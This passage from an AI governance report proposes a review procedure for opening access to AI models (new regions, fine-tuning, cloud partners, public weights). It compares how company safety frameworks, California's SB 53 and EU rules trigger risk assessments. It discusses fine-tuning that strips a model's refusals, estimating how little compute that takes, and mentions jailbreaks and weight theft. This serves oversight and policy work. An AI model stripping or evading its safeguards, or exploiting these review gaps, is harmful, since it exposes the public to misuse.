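The last objection is the hardest to answer, and it reflects a wider disagreement. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues want regulators to turn safety cases into hard standards where they can, because clear rules are more objective. Feakins and colleagues reply that safety cases are valuable because they are flexible and fit the particular system. Buhl and colleagues see drawbacks to both approaches, since rules can have loopholes and reviewers can pass an inadequate case.

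A developer or regulator can combine the two approaches for changes of access. A simple rule can determine when a review takes place, so that nobody can avoid one by choosing a convenient label. The amount of work the review involves can then depend on the claims.

### A decision procedure

No standard for AI sets out such a review. The following procedure is a proposal that combines the ideas above.

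1. **Decide whether a review is needed.** Start one if the change would let anyone new send requests, train the model, hold the weights or run the safeguards.
2. **Check whether the developer can reverse the change** within the time its safety case allows for correcting a problem. If it cannot, it must finish the remaining steps before opening access, and its argument must cover the whole time that copies may exist.
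3. **Mark the claims.** Compare the new access with the access that the safety case originally covered, and mark each claim as sound, unsupported or false.
4. **Look for new dangers**, including new users, new abilities and effects on other products.
5. **Estimate the risk again**, counting only the safeguards that will still be running.
6. **Choose an outcome.** If every claim is sound and the risk is acceptable, amend the scope. If some claims are unsupported, collect the missing evidence first. If a false claim is essential and the developer cannot repair it, use a different argument or keep access closed.

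Applied to the four cases, it gives these results.

| | New region | Hosted fine-tuning, vetted customers | Cloud partner | Public weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can the developer reverse it? | Yes | Yes, by stopping jobs and deleting versions | It can end the service, but cannot be sure that every copy is gone | No |
| False claims | None | Refusals stay as tested | Only the developer holds the weights | Safeguards stay in place; the developer can correct problems in time |
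| Claims to check | Classifiers and identity checks work locally | Classifiers, bans and detectors work on tuned versions; training adds no dangerous ability | The partner is secure, installs patches promptly and passes on its logs | Any that a new argument would use |
| New dangers | More people attempting harm | Tuned versions inside public products | Theft from the partner | Better-funded attackers; practice for attacks on hosted models |
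| Outcome | Amend the scope after local tests | Wait for a red team with the same fine-tuning access | Wait for a security audit, and add claims about the partner | Use a different argument or keep the weights closed |

The invented example from the section on estimated risk shows what the fifth step might involve. The developer tolerates an uplift of 0.3D a year, and ten attempts a year through the API produce an uplift of 0.1D, or 0.01D each. If evasion is equally hard in the new region, attempts could rise to 30 a year before the uplift reached the limit. The developer would have to amend its estimate, but a small new market would be unlikely to triple the attempts.

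If all ten attempts used hosted fine-tuning, the uplift would be 0.4D. Suppose vetting keeps out a share v of the misusers, who go back to the ordinary API. The uplift is then

0.1D × v + 0.4D × (1 − v)

which is within the limit if v is at least one third. The vetting therefore does not have to be perfect, but the developer needs evidence, from people who try to get through it, that it stops this many.

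For the cloud partner, the result depends on the chance of a leak. If the weights leak and spread, the uplift rises from 0.1D to about 0.89D and stays there. When the chance that a leak has already happened is q, the expected uplift is

0.1D + 0.79D × q

which exceeds 0.3D once q passes about 25%. If the chance of a leak is 10% a year, q reaches 27% after three years. If it is 2% a year, q does not pass 25% until the fifteenth year. The developer could thus justify the arrangement for a limited period and then review it. But the expected figure is an average of two very different situations. If a leak does occur, the uplift is almost three times the limit, so the developer also needs a plan for that event.

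A public release starts at that higher figure, and the developer has nothing left to adjust.

The procedure takes more work than choosing a label, and for the new region most of that work would confirm that little has changed. A developer can reduce the work by setting some rules in advance. For example, it could state in the scope that it may enter any country where its classifiers pass a set test in the local language, and then run only that test for each new country. It could not write such a rule for public weights, because testing its own safeguards doesn't show what people will do without them.

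Some forms and procedures will still require a single label, and the choice may matter under legal definitions of "modification". A reasonable default is to label a decision a change to the system if it removes a safeguard or lets someone else alter the weights, and a change to the deployment otherwise. Under this default, the new region and the cloud partner are changes to the deployment, while hosted fine-tuning and public weights are changes to the system. Giving the cloud partner the right to fine-tune the model would also be a change to the system.

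## What do company frameworks and laws require when access is opened?

Under the procedure proposed above, any widening of access would start a review. Most company policies and laws instead call for an assessment when a developer launches a more capable model or changes an existing one, or when someone uses a certain amount of computing power. A developer that publishes the weights of last year's model does none of these things, so whether the release requires an assessment depends on the exact wording of each trigger. It also matters who must make the assessment and what it must show.

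### Rules that mention access

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has the most direct trigger for opened access. This voluntary policy covers severe harm, defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It applies to new models and to significant changes in how OpenAI deploys an existing one, such as enabling fine-tuning or releasing weights, if the earlier report on the model's capabilities or safeguards no longer reasonably applies. Treating opened access as a deployment change does little harm here, because OpenAI also considers whether the earlier evidence still holds.

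OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a group of leaders from across the company, recommends the safeguards. Senior management can accept or reject its advice, and a board committee oversees their decisions. Before deploying a model that has reached the High capability level, OpenAI has to show that its safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm.

A company can review its decision to open fine-tuning without testing the models that customers then produce. Fortune (2025) reported that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, welcomed the updated framework overall but criticised it for no longer requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models. Without such tests, a reviewer could approve fine-tuning based on the original model's scores and miss any ability that customers' training adds. OpenAI knows how to run these tests, because it tested dangerous fine-tuned versions of gpt-oss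 before release.

The trigger may also change, because OpenAI was preparing another version of the framework in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). None of the posts on OpenAI's *Safety* news page between 7 October and 9 November announces a new version.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) also treats access as part of the decision to deploy a model. Its voluntary guidance on misuse risk, which reached a second draft in January 2025, advises developers to assess the risk before deployment and warns that they have few ways to reverse a release of weights.

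Under its 2025 framework, Meta, long the best-known American developer of open-weight models, would not release a model it rated high-risk until it had reduced the risk to moderate. But Meta released its most advanced open-weight models that year without publishing an assessment against the framework, as *Beyond the Binary* points out, so outsiders could not check whether Meta had applied its own rule. The framework did not commit Meta to publishing such an assessment. The French developer Mistral had published only a framework for moderating inputs, with no capability testing.

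Licences are a weak substitute for such a review. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but its models were allegedly used for Chinese military purposes. China's 2023 rules for generative AI apply to both open and closed models, but *Beyond the Binary* describes them as mainly concerned with content control, intellectual property and user rights.

### Rules that wait for a more capable model

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from 8 July, does not list fine-tuning access or weight release as a trigger for extra risk analysis. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on its deployed models every three to six months. Between reports, it publishes an extra analysis if it publicly deploys a model that is "significantly more capable" than those it has already analysed. Opening access to an existing model does not itself change the model's capabilities, so no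 extra analysis is required.

Anthropic would still have to account for the change eventually. It promises either to keep its practices in line with the safeguards described in a Risk Report or to track and report noteworthy changes, generally in the next report. It also says it should try hard to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly increase the risk. Opening fine-tuning would probably count as a noteworthy change, because fine-tuning by customers can weaken the model's refusals.

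However, Anthropic could take about seven months to report that it had opened access, far longer than the one-month deadline in the example safety case. Each report describes the situation on a date up to 30 days before publication, and the next report may be published six months later. If Anthropic opened access the day after one report's cut-off date, the change might not appear until the next report.

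Another commitment would apply to a public release sooner. For models that could significantly help people with basic training to make biological or chemical weapons, Anthropic plans to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, the stricter tier it first activated in May 2025. These include classifiers, access controls, rewards for reporting jailbreaks, and security for the weights. Anthropic could keep most of these protections running if it let customers fine-tune such a model, but not on copies that people had downloaded. Publishing the weights would therefore go against this plan, even though the policy doesn't mention doing so.

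The policy's industry-wide recommendations have a similar gap. They call on developers to make a strong argument that using their products or stealing their weights would not make people much more likely to cause a catastrophe. Hosted fine-tuning is a product, but downloading published weights is not clearly either product use or theft. Reading this as an exemption would be strange, since a downloader ends up with the same files as a thief, but the recommendation would be clearer if it explicitly included published weights.

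When Anthropic revised its security standard in May 2025, it said the weapons threat it had in mind involved many people having a model without safeguards. It thought a universal jailbreak was more likely to cause this than theft. Releasing the weights publicly would have the same result without a jailbreak or theft.

Anthropic's staff write the Risk Report, and its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer approve it. The report must set out the risk that remains after safeguards and explain whether the benefits justify it. If an argument about marginal risk plays a major part in the decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps govern the company, must also approve the report. An open release defended by comparison with existing open models would therefore need wider approval than one defended on absolute risk. The Responsible Scaling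 Officer also reviews major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, and so should see an arrangement with a cloud partner.

In plans from October 2024, Anthropic (2026) proposed assessing the trustworthiness of partners who needed adjusted safeguards, and the benefits of their work. This vetting would make up for the relaxed safeguard. The same reasoning could support fine-tuning for selected customers, provided the company measured how well the vetting worked.

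Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in September 2025, also ties its requirements to capability. Once a model reaches a critical capability level, the company writes a safety case, which an internal governance body must find adequate before an external launch. This review clearly applies to a first launch. Whether it applies again when the company offers fine-tuning for an already available model, or releases its weights, depends largely on whether the company counts that as another launch.

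### Rules that wait for a changed model

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The law's definition of deployment includes making a model available for others to modify or copy, so offering fine-tuning and publishing weights both count.

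But developers have to report only if the model is also new or substantially modified. Suppose a developer has offered a model through an API for a year and then publishes the weights unaltered. The model is not new, and the developer can argue that it has not modified it. Large developers, those with yearly revenue above $500 million, must explain in a published framework how they decide when a modification is substantial, so they partly decide for themselves when they have to report. Their reports must summarise their assessment of catastrophic risk.

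New York amended its RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, to follow California's law closely, so the same question is likely to arise there.

SB 53 also requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish, so a company that listed opened access as a trigger in its framework would turn a voluntary promise into a legal duty. OpenAI publishes its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice, while its separate Preparedness Framework covers practices that may go beyond the law. The explicit mention of fine-tuning and weight release is in the Preparedness Framework, where it probably has less legal force.

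The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter applies to models with systemic risk, and the act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations falls into this category. Signatories must take their release and distribution strategy into account when choosing safeguards, which should withstand deliberate attacks, including fine-tuning. A developer planning an open release therefore has to consider how others might remove the model's refusals before it publishes anything. According to *Beyond the Binary*, the Code also encourages pre-release safeguards, clear documentation and warnings to downstream users, because monitoring is difficult after an open release.

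OpenAI says it will apply the Code to later changes by reassessing the systemic risk and updating its Model Report, as appropriate, if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its basis for accepting the risk has been "materially undermined". Its examples are further training that materially changes the model's capabilities, new uses or integrations that materially increase the risk, and a serious incident. Opening access is not among these examples, but it plainly meets the general test if the developer accepted the risk because its safeguards would stay in place.

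Under a narrower provision, OpenAI decides every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating, and it considers an update unnecessary if a model's capabilities have not materially changed. Publishing a model's weights doesn't change its capabilities, so a hurried reviewer might conclude that no update was due, even though the separate duty that applies when a report's basis is undermined would still hold.

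OpenAI also records the foreseeable conditions under which its justification for accepting the risk might stop holding. That record would be a good place to state that the company hosts the weights and that customers cannot train the model. A later decision to open access would then contradict a recorded condition.

### The triggers compared

| Document | Does opening access trigger a new assessment? | Who must make it? | What must it show? |
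|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Yes, if the old reports no longer reasonably apply | OpenAI; its Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations | At the High level, safeguards sufficiently minimise severe harm |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | Not by name; the next Risk Report should cover changed safeguards | Anthropic; its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer approve | The remaining risk, and whether benefits justify it |
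| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework (2025) | If the company treats it as a launch at a critical capability level | Google DeepMind; an internal body approves | An adequate safety case |
| Meta, framework of 2025 | Release of weights did | Meta | Risk no higher than moderate |
| EU Code of Practice | Yes, if it materially undermines the basis for accepting the risk | The model's provider | Systemic risk is still acceptable, given how the provider releases the model |
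| Commission guidelines on modifiers | No; they count the computing used in a modification | A modifier above the threshold | Compliance with a provider's duties |
| California's SB 53 (New York's amended act is similar) | Unclear if the weights stay the same | The frontier developer | For large developers, a summary of the catastrophic risk assessment |
| NIST draft guidance | Yes, as voluntary advice | The developer | Misuse risk is acceptable before deployment |

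### A small fine-tune and a large threshold

Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, someone who modifies another provider's model becomes the provider of the new version, with a provider's legal duties, only if the modification is significant. As a rough test, a modification is significant if it uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model. If the modifier cannot find out that figure, the test is a third of the relevant legal threshold instead. The full threshold is 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and 10²³ for other general-purpose models.

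Take a hypothetical model with 100 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up its weights), which its developer trained with 10²⁵ operations. A third of that is about 3.3 × 10²⁴. A common approximation for the computing that training needs is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Suppose someone removes the model's refusals by training it on a million tokens, a high estimate given how few examples Qi and colleagues needed. The fine-tune takes 6 × 10¹¹ × 10⁶ = 6 × 10¹⁷ operations. The table compares it with other changes to the same model.

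| Change | Training tokens | Operations | Share of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing the weights | None | None | 0% |
| Removing refusals | 1 million | 6 × 10¹⁷ | About 0.00002% |
| Teaching a filtered subject, with as much text as O'Brien and colleagues used | 300 million | 1.8 × 10²⁰ | About 0.005% |
| Smallest modification that meets the threshold | 5.6 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 100% |

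If a million people each removed the model's refusals separately, they would together use less than a fifth of the computing set as the threshold. Each modified copy would refuse almost no harmful requests, whereas the original model refused almost all of them.

The same fine-tune would not have triggered a review on its own under older company policies either. Anthropic's 2024 policy required a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that also counts gains in efficiency, or after six months of accumulated improvements following training. Only the six-month condition would have led to a review of the fine-tuned model.

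Lowering the threshold would not solve the problem. Computing power roughly measures how much training someone has done, and removing refusals takes so little training that the Commission would have to divide its figure by more than five million to include this fine-tune. The lower threshold would also cover a law firm that trained the model on a million tokens of contracts, because that fine-tune needs exactly as much computing power.

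### Why regulators use thresholds anyway

*The Open-Weight Paradox* describes this as a regulatory blind spot, in which the most dangerous modifications are too small for the rules to cover. The criticism is correct about the party that modifies the model. But the Commission had reasons for choosing this kind of measure, and the alternatives also have problems.

One reason for basing the rule on compute is legal certainty. A company can estimate the compute a fine-tuning job will use before it starts, and so find out whether it will become a provider. Under a rule based on the model's behaviour, the company would find out only after training, and the result would depend on the test. Two laboratories could test the same model with different requests and disagree about whether its refusals had weakened enough to matter.

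Extending providers' legal duties to everyone who modifies a model would burden small modifiers. By 2025, Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models, according to *The Open-Weight Paradox*, and users increasingly published their own altered versions. The EU requires providers of general-purpose models to prepare technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and summarise their training data. Few hobbyists or small businesses could do all this for a modest fine-tune. A rule that applied whenever fine-tuning weakened a model's refusals would also cover many people who had weakened them by accident while training on harmless data.

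Someone preparing an attack would also be unlikely to register as a provider and submit the paperwork, so extending the duties to everyone who modifies a model would mostly affect honest people.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* suggests other ways to regulate people who modify models. Under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, a business that deploys a modified model can be liable for the damage it causes. That gives companies a reason to test the models they build on, but does little about misuse outside commerce. The paper also proposes chips that can verify and log training runs, with limits on unverified computing. These limits have the same problem as the Commission's threshold, because a limit low enough to stop a million-token fine-tune would also stop much ordinary work. Chips already in use also lack these controls.

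These reasons for a compute threshold apply to modifiers, and are much weaker objections to a separate rule for the developer that opens access. A developer knows the day it will accept its first fine-tuning job or upload its weights, and a regulator can easily find out, so the rule would be at least as certain as one based on compute. Only a few companies develop models capable of large-scale harm, and they already have staff who assess risk. SB 53 could include such a rule by requiring a report when a developer first lets outsiders train or copy a frontier model, whether or not the weights have changed.

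Even then, the law would not cover someone who removes a published model's refusals and shares the result. That person has used too little computing power to count as a provider under the Commission's guidelines, and would not count as the developer under an access rule.
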